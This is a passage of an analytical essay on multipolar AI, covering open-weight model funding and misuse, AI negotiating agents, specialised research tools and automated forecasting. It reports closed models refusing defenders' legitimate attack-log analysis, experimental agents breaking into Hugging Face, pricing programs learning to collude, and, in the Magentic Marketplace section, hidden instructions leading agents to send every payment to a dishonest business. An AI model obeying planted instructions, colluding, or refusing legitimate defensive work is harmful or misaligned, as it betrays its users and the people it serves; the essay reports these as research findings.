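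The money therefore has to come from investors or from companies that benefit indirectly, such as Nvidia, which sells chips, and Alibaba and Google, which sell cloud computing. According to Mint, Nvidia develops its own open Nemotron models and in August 2026 announced a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside to support open AI in the United States. A later section covers public funding, another possible source.

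Companies can stop publishing their best models whenever this no longer suits them. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus, although it has published many other Qwen models. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, but it keeps its best models closed. Google similarly publishes the small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. A company that publishes only its weaker models can gain goodwill and outside developers without giving away its main product.

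The strongest open models come mainly from a few Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. In Epoch's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and gpt-oss-120b 140.8, though the American model is eight months older. The House committees concluded that the United States had no open model with the price and performance the market required. They recommended a national programme to build such models and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. If three or four companies withheld the weights of their next models, open models could fall further behind closed ones within months.

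### The dispute over misuse

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't undo a release. The supplier of a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can run them privately and often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. In the joint test of Kimi K3, safeguards did not stop the model from helping with offensive hacking.

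In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing the fixes, as open-source projects normally do, revealed the flaws to anyone with a capable enough model.

Supporters of open weights reply that critics should consider marginal risk, or how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. Kostanyan argues that sophisticated attackers already have capable AI and that restrictions mostly hold back defenders. When OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the leading closed models refused to analyse the attack records because the work looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more.

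In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face incident does show an open model helping a defender, but it is a single case, and a closed provider could have solved the problem by giving verified defenders special access.

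Marginal risk is a sensible standard for judging a single release, but it works poorly across a long series. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, the total increase in risk over three years may be large even though each release adds little.

The lag offers a partial compromise, since defenders can use the best closed models for several months before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. This works best for software, where defenders can find and fix flaws in that time. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so defenders still have some time. A few months would help much less against an engineered pathogen, because nobody can patch the human body like software. It would therefore be reasonable to support open weights for most models and oppose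 them for any that gave substantial help with biological weapons.

### What would keep open models close

Market data show that followers can stay within several months of the frontier on many tests, at much lower prices, as long as a few companies are willing to pay for the work. The data don't show whether published methods, distillation or cheaper computation helped followers most, because all three operated at once. They also don't show how far ahead unreleased models are. Past lags are a poor guide to a future in which AI speeds up research, because a lag of the same few months could then leave followers much further behind in capability.

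Several of these conditions are now at risk. The US Commerce Department has announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, which would make training harder for the companies that develop the best open models. Leading laboratories have reasons to publish less and to block distillation, especially after the dispute with xAI.

To stay close, open developers need chips, new ideas that they can invent or legally copy, and funders who keep paying after a model is released for free. Funding from more countries and from organisations with different interests would also help.

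## Experiments with AI systems that negotiate and mediate for people

If capable models become widely available, many people could have an AI system acting for them. Duettmann argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that these systems could make a central broker unnecessary. Her argument depends on how well they search, bargain and enforce agreements. Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents search and haggle in simulated markets, and in one case over real goods, but have hardly tested enforcement.

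### A deal that costs too much to negotiate

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a bakery would earn an extra $600 a year by running a noisy fan at night. Its ten neighbours have a right to quiet, and each would accept the noise for $40. Negotiating costs $30 of time per neighbour if people do it themselves, and $1 if AI representatives do it.

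| | People negotiate | AI representatives negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's extra earnings | $600 | $600 |
| Harm to ten neighbours | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of reaching agreement | $300 | $10 |
| Net benefit of a deal | −$100 | $190 |

People negotiating for themselves would leave the fan off. With AI representatives, the bakery could pay each neighbour $50. Each neighbour would be $10 better off, and the bakery would keep $90 after fees.

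If the law gave the bakery a right to make noise, the fan would still run, because the neighbours would pay at most $400 to stop it, but they would get no compensation for the noise. When bargaining is easy, the fan runs under either rule, and who gains depends on which side starts with the legal right.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines AI agents constantly making such deals. A delivery truck's agent might see a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pay the residents or take another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a joint price. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

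### Neighbours who hold out for more

Even with AI representatives, the bakery's deal could fail. After fees, the bakery can spend up to $590. If nine neighbours accept $50 each, $140 is left, and the tenth can demand nearly all of it. If two neighbours each demand $140 and the other eight accept $50, the total is $680 and the deal collapses.

Krier suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software uses these figures to make one offer that pays everyone the same amount. He expects members to be honest, since an inflated figure could prevent a deal and wouldn't increase that member's payment. His reasoning fails if everyone has to consent, because the common payment must then match the highest figure. A neighbour who enters $55 instead of $40 raises everyone's payment to $55, and the bakery still accepts because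 the total is only $550.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the problem gets worse in large groups where everyone must consent.

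Krier also proposes charging people a fee based on the price they claim, and making those who block a project compensate everyone who loses as a result. Both measures would discourage holding out, but somebody has to impose them, since holdouts won't volunteer to pay. He accepts that a state must still define rights, enforce contracts and prevent catastrophic attacks, so his scheme would reduce a central authority's role but not eliminate it.

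### Cheaper search and new congestion

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to be adopted first in markets that already use human agents or large matching platforms, such as property and recruitment. They also expect agents to do better when their owner's wishes are simple. A house seller, for example, mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things.

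Agents could also make better matching methods practical. The deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, pairs members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. It requires everyone to rank their options, which is impractical for a job seeker with thousands of vacancies to consider. An agent could produce the ranking from a plain description of what the person wants.

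However, an action that takes no effort loses its value as a signal. Shahidi and colleagues cite employers who now receive large numbers of AI-written applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. They conclude that only evidence can settle whether agents will make people better off overall.

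### A simulated market at Microsoft

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents represent customers and businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The purchase is worth nothing to the customer if even one requested item or feature is missing. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

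GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search always returned the three best matches. The commercial models did worse with ordinary text search, but still beat a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored features such as seating.

Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. This is a problem for Duettmann's proposal, because AI representatives are supposed to consider far more potential partners than a person could.

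All the models also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In such a market, a business would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its product or price. Developers might be able to fix this by making agents wait for several offers.

Deception may be harder to fix. The researchers had some businesses add false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the dishonest business. People who run a small model at home to stay independent of large companies may therefore be the easiest to cheat.

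### When one side has a better model

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every other model and against itself. The table covers 39 negotiations in which every pair of models shown reached a deal.

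| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Price, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | About 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | About 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
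| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Using a weak model cost sellers much more than it cost buyers, and it would reduce sellers' profits by a larger percentage than prices. If an item costs the seller $80 and sells for $86 instead of $94, the price falls by less than 9% but the profit falls by more than half.

Weak models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price.

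Larger versions of Qwen2.5 got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent strong link between a model's size and its performance on a different benchmark. Sellers with a monopoly got higher prices on that benchmark, and a more skilled buyer would still have no other seller to turn to.

Agents can also take too long to agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models on supply-chain contracts in which the parties had private information. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but needed about three rounds on average, against 1.25 for ideally rational players. After a deduction for delay, they kept only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational players. The deduction may be too large for many real deals. As Shahidi and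 colleagues point out, an agent that negotiates for longer uses only more computing power, so an extra round should matter little unless the goods are urgent.

### Claude agents trade real goods

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then traded on the office messaging system without consulting their owners again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

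Anthropic also ran the market three more times without anyone exchanging goods. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller (about 13% of the average price) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (about 12%). For example, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38.

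The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

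Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes the price difference credible for this group, even though the company sells the better model and benefits if people believe that model quality matters. The participants were colleagues trading cheap belongings, and strangers with more at stake would probably bargain harder.

### Whether better models would shift wealth

These differences would add up if people negotiated much of what they buy. A household that negotiated $20,000 of its spending each year would lose $400 at 2% and $2,400 at 12%. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that inequality can also come from how many agents people have, since someone with a hundred agents can pursue a hundred opportunities at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such advantages will probably compound, because agents keep doing valuable work. The savings from one year's deals could pay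 for a better agent the next year.

Krier expects the gap to be temporary. He notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests that governments could give people vouchers for a basic agent until prices fall. Shahidi and colleagues also expect competition to keep prices low, since copying software costs almost nothing. But they add that prices could rise with the stakes if more computing power produced better results. Someone selling a company might then spend $10,000 on computing for one negotiation, while someone renting a flat couldn't justify spending $100.

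Vouchers would help people who have no assistance, but they wouldn't close the gap in quality between agents. When two agents haggle over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a tenant with a basic agent would still do badly against a landlord with an excellent one. Cheap agents would help poorer people most with tasks that don't depend on beating another agent, such as finding a benefit they are entitled to or spotting an unfair charge.

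### Mediation within groups

An AI system can also work for a whole group. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they tested on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement that won this simulated vote, collected their criticism and wrote a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together on average.

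The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study doesn't show that the system is better than a professional. Members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check facts. Members also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. The bakery's neighbours might all agree that their street should be quiet and good for business, and still argue over who gets $140. A harder test would compare AI with professional mediators in disputes where participants could lose money or land.

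Cities have started to use related tools. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about its future. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes on each other's proposals, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. Far more people took part than a town meeting could hold, but they were volunteers, and the city still made the decisions.

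Forethought expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to coordinate and handle disagreements. A reader replied that the real breakthrough would be an intermediary that all parties trust to be neutral. But this would bring back a central broker, and a company that mediated thousands of disputes would learn what each party was privately willing to accept. Groups could limit the company's power by choosing among rival mediators, or by using secure multi-party computation to keep that information secret.

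### Loyalty to the user or to the supplier

Trustees and lawyers owe a legal duty of loyalty. They must act for the benefit of the people they serve, keep confidences, avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest and take no secret profit. An AI system can't legally owe this duty, so the company that supplies it would have to.

This would be quite demanding for a supplier. It couldn't accept hidden commissions from shops or use one customer's spending limit to help another customer bargain. It would need informed consent to represent both sides of a deal. Since the employees in Project Deal couldn't tell a good agent from a weaker one, it should also have to tell customers when it switched them to a cheaper model.

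Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends them. A platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform the most. A user's own agent can compare several platforms, but it depends on the company that supplies the model.

Krier thinks an agent should obey the law first, then its supplier's terms, and serve its user within those limits. He expects competition to enforce loyalty, because customers will leave suppliers whose agents serve them badly. But customers can only do that if they notice the bad service, and Project Deal suggests they may not. An agent that has learned someone's preferences over several years would also be hard to replace. Independent tests could help customers spot disloyal agents, for example by giving an agent two equally good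 offers, one of which pays its supplier a commission.

Platforms can also block users' agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that existing American law and terms of service give platforms almost unlimited discretion to do so. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a court's preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user.

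Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent. Agents should identify themselves. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and should restrict them only as much as needed to prevent concrete harm. Platforms have some reason to object, since they pay for the traffic and may lose advertising income. But if each platform admits only its own agent, people can't have representatives that are loyal to them.

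### Collusion and cascades

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), divides the dangers of many interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs in a simulated market could learn to collude without exchanging any messages, keeping prices high by punishing price cuts. Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies, so it may not cover programs that keep prices high in this way.

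Krier's coalitions also face this difficulty, because software that helps 10,000 residents bargain together could help landlords form a cartel. A rule against all coordination would protect tenants from the cartel but also stop the residents from organising. Lawmakers would have to decide which groups may coordinate, much as labour law lets workers form unions while competition law stops companies from fixing prices.

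A cascade happens when agents react to one another faster than people can intervene. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated traders responded to each other's sales. Agents with the same weakness can also fail together. Every model tested in Magentic Marketplace favoured early offers, so a wide choice of AI suppliers would not have protected customers from that mistake.

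### Identity, reputation and limits

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, proposes managing these dangers by designing the markets where agents trade. It calls a set of linked markets for AI agents a "sandbox economy", whose "permeability" is how strongly events inside and outside it affect each other. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so the paper calls for safeguards to be in place beforehand. A market could, for instance, hold all payments for an hour to give people time to stop a run of bad deals before any money left.

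Markets also need a way to punish cheating. Reputation works poorly if an agent's owner can abandon a bad name and start again, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent with a good record earns $20 a week more than a newcomer, and a new identity takes ten weeks to become equally trusted. If a new identity costs $1, cheating costs the owner $201 in total, so the owner profits by stealing from any customer who entrusts the agent with more than that. A $1,000 deposit that the owner loses after a proven fraud would raise this threshold to $1,201. Alternatively, the market could let new agents handle only small sums.

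The owner could also create hundreds of identities that recommend each other. Shahidi and colleagues describe systems, such as the World Foundation's iris scans, that prevent this by proving that each account belongs to a different person. A small fee for each message or application would make mass manipulation expensive and reduce the congestion in job markets. But whoever runs the identity system could shut a person out of every market that relies on it, so a multipolar version would need several independent issuers.

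### What high-stakes use would need

In simulated markets, unlike real ones, researchers know exactly what each customer wants and can measure how much an agent loses. This makes them good for finding faults such as the preference for first offers. But the experiments described here test deals between two parties, while Duettmann hopes for cooperation among many. Suppose 100 parties independently decide whether to accept a joint agreement, each with a 98.9% probability of accepting, the agreement rate in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. All 100 would accept only about a third of the time, even if nobody deliberately held out. Researchers could test this with larger groups in which some agents gain by refusing.

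Tests of enforcement would need situations in which cheating is profitable. The employees in Project Deal worked together and met to swap their goods, so they had little opportunity to cheat. A better trial would have strangers' agents agree on work due several weeks later, then compare how well deposits, reputation and ordinary contracts make people keep their word. It could also test cooperation through readable code, once that works outside simple games.

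Experimental markets also have to run long enough for dishonest participants to learn. Neither the agents nor the businesses in Magentic Marketplace adapted to earlier deals, whereas real sellers would spend months looking for weaknesses in a popular model. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people should keep control of important transactions. That seems sensible for buying a house, but someone who must approve hundreds of small deals a day will soon stop reading them.

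Finally, customers need a remedy when an agent fails them. Shahidi and colleagues point to the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which makes companies responsible for defective software and updates. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. A customer whose agent paid too much would have to notice the overpayment and then rely on other laws.

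## Head-to-head tests of specialised scientific AI and automated forecasting

AI representatives could help people make deals, but they wouldn't change who builds the most capable systems. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann also proposes spreading capability itself through research tools that each excel in one scientific field and automated forecasters that compete with one another. Both proposals rest on the testable claim that many specialised or independent systems can match or beat one general system.

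### Intelligence as a collection of services

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of systems that each do one bounded task, could provide everything people might want from a superintelligent agent. A translation service, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate and would have no reason to plan for the future or gather power.

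Drexler's argument that services could also automate AI research is short:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate the tasks that people do.
2. AI research consists of such tasks, including proposing designs, running experiments and testing the results.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate AI research.

Separate services can share the work of developing AI, so no single system has to improve itself. If a hospital wanted a tool for reading scans, one service could interpret the request, another could suggest designs, and others could build, test and monitor the tool. The finished tool could read scans but not develop AI. Drexler concludes that self-improving agents would add little value, since the services could already do anything useful that such an agent could.

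One objection is that some buyers want the unsupervised agents that Drexler leaves out. A person who wants money and doesn't care how an AI system earns it has a reason to buy one. Drexler also accepts that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like one.

For multipolarity, ownership is a bigger problem. One company could come to run every service because, as Drexler himself notes, developers who pool experience from many deployed systems can gain a decisive advantage. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

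Language models have since made it harder to think of AI as a set of separate services, because one model can translate, write code and summarise medical papers. Training on one kind of text helps with others. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he hadn't expected. He has a point, since people mostly use these models for one bounded task at a time, but a few companies' models now perform thousands of those tasks.

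### Tests of specialised research tools

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues made BrainGPT by training a small open-weight language model, Mistral-7B, on neuroscience papers. In 2024 they tested it on pairs of abstracts, where the task was to pick the one from a published study over the one with altered results. BrainGPT scored 86%, and Mistral-7B scored 83% without the neuroscience training. General language models averaged 81%, and the 171 neuroscientists who took part averaged 63%.

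Specialisation added about three percentage points, while the general models already led the experts by 18. The format also suited language models, which only had to identify the more probable of two texts. Choosing between two written results is much easier than deciding which experiment to run.

In Stanford's Virtual Lab, several AI agents played a principal investigator, an immunologist and other specialists, and held meetings to plan a project. They combined AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how proteins fit together, with two other protein tools to design nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against the Covid virus. Human researchers wrote only about 1% of the words in the discussions. The researchers then made and tested 92 designs in the lab, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus. This was a useful scientific result, but it came from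 a single project that did not compare the agents with human teams.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built PaperQA2 to answer questions using scientific papers. In FutureHouse's own 2024 test of 248 multiple-choice biology questions, PaperQA2 got 66% right and PhD-level biologists got 68%. Both could decline to answer. Of the questions they answered, PaperQA2 got 85% right and the biologists got 74%.

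Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a more ambitious system called Kosmos in 2025. It reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours, then writes a report. Scientists who checked 102 statements from its reports judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy was only 58% for statements that combined findings into an interpretation, which are the ones a scientist would most want to rely on.

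The best evidence that a specialised model can beat general ones comes from ether0, which FutureHouse built by training an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters on about 640,000 chemistry problems. It outperformed the frontier models of mid-2025 at designing molecules, but frontier models have improved a great deal since then. A fair test today would give an unmodified frontier model the same papers, tools and computing budget as the specialised model, and would include tasks that neither developer had chosen.

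### What the specialists run on

Some of these specialists are separate systems, while others are general models with tools and instructions. In the Virtual Lab, the immunologist and principal investigator agents were both GPT-4o with different instructions. Specialists built on a closed model depend on a supplier that can withdraw it.

| System | Built on | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold-Multimer | A network trained on protein structures | Nobody, once a user has the weights |
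| BrainGPT and ether0 | Open-weight models from Mistral | Nobody, once a user has the weights |
| PaperQA2 | A language model that the user can choose | The supplier, if the model is closed |
| Virtual Lab's agents | GPT-4o | OpenAI |

AlphaFold comes closest to Drexler's idea of an AI service, because it does one thing extremely well and a general model can call it when needed. But it succeeded partly because scientists had spent decades collecting protein structures in a public database. Few fields have so much clean data about such a well-defined problem. Elsewhere, developers will usually build a specialised model from a general one, so they will depend on somebody continuing to release good general models.

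### How to score a forecast

Automated forecasting is easier to test, because forecasts can be checked once the outcomes are known. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana gives two events a 90% chance each, Ben gives them 60% each, and only one happens. Ana scores 0.01 on the event that happens and 0.81 on the other, for an average of 0.41. Ben scores 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.26. Ana's higher score is worse, because she was more confident in the event that didn't happen.

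Averaging several forecasts can improve the score, but only if the forecasts differ. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 90%, another gives it 50%, and the event happens. Their scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, so it would be zero if both forecasters had said 70%.

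With a larger group, the benefit of averaging depends on how closely the errors are correlated. If n forecasters have errors of the same variance V, and each pair has correlation r, the error of their average has variance V × (r + (1 − r)/n). Averaging ten forecasters therefore reduces the variance by 72% if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 21% if it is 0.77. In the second case, adding a thousand more forecasters would bring the reduction to only 23%.

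### How similar the errors of different models are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers seemed likely to have been in some models' training data. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

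That conclusion seems too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who each forecast 50% for every toss of a fair coin would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, even though neither had misjudged anything. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore reflect how unpredictable the events were. A better comparison would calculate the same correlation for individual humans on the same questions.

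Averaging the three models' forecasts would have been somewhat more accurate than using the best model alone, so the models are not quite a "single oracle". Individually they scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182 (lower is better). Their scores, biases and correlations imply that a plain average would have scored about 0.150. Metaculus's human community scored 0.084, but its members could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and some background.

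Other evidence points to shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of the shared outcome by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, as expected, but so did more accurate models. If that continues, groups of AI forecasters will become less diverse as models improve. Luo's neuroscience test gives some hope for groups that mix humans and models, because the models mostly found the same questions hard, while humans struggled with different ones.

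Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had started to copy the models' biases after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their shared movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some copying.

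### The tournaments of 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

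Metaculus tests bots against stronger opponents in a separate series, where ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. It combines the forecasts on each side, mostly by taking the median. The table shows the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
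| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is a 0.26-point lead for the professionals, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

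ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and half from databases such as economic statistics. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

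The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Metaculus's comparison, which also finds near-parity, is more convincing because the humans and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time.

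### One model or several

Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, and another model reviews their reasoning. GreeneiBot2, which won the bots' tournament in spring 2026, searched for information with several services and combined the results of repeated runs. The developer of that season's best open-source bot used several frontier models, and included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from the others'. The Hindustan Times describes Liang's budget but not his choice of models.

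Combining different models may not improve a bot's forecasting score. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot developers from spring 2026, found no clear relationship between combining models and performance (correlation −0.10 across 41 bots). The developers also differed in skill and effort, which could hide a real benefit. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) still recommends combining three to seven runs from different model families, based on a wider range of studies.

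Metaculus tested the effect of team size more directly by varying the number of bots in its spring team. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although the difference could be noise. Much larger teams did clearly worse. In the summer, according to Wilson, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 scored −12.08. A few good bots may forecast better than one, but adding hundreds of weaker bots to a simple median makes the forecast worse.

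Specialised AI forecasters have a short-lived advantage over the general models they use. An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides its research (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *AI forecasting in 2026* estimated that a good program was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put unmodified general models about six months behind the specialists. To stay ahead, a specialist has to keep improving and usually has to keep buying the newest general model.

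### Whether prediction markets are multipolar

Duettmann argues that prediction markets are a multipolar technology, because they combine the local knowledge of many competing participants instead of leaving the analysis to one system. Markets reward people for knowing something that others don't. Suppose most traders consult similar models, which all give a bank a 20% chance of failing when the true chance is 40%. A contract that pays $1 if the bank fails will cost about 20 cents but be worth 40 cents on average. Anyone who spots the mistake can expect to double their money, and their purchases push the price towards 40 cents.

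Some of the best evidence for Duettmann's claim comes from Dominus (2026), a critic of ForecastBench. The benchmark gives entrants the current market price with each market question, so they could match the market by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus calculated that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price and that none had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number tested. So it was still hard for any single system to improve on the combined judgement of many traders. Some AI developers report large profits from betting, including one from the start-up Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but when many people bet, the luckiest will have impressive records regardless of skill.

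Markets are less multipolar if the participants all use the same few models. A thousand traders who consult the same three models can look like a broad consensus while repeating one mistake, and anyone who notices it needs enough money to move the price. Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate consumer betting sites soon, leaving little profit for ordinary users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. He also says hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts. A hedge fund that buys a good forecast has a strong incentive to keep it secret, whereas market prices are public.

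Liang's victory suggests that individuals can still build a good forecaster, even though they cannot train the underlying model. Automated forecasts are also cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A small charity could afford that and compare answers based on models from different suppliers. Prediction markets therefore seem to spread influence among those who interpret information, but not among those who supply the models.

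### From tournaments to decisions

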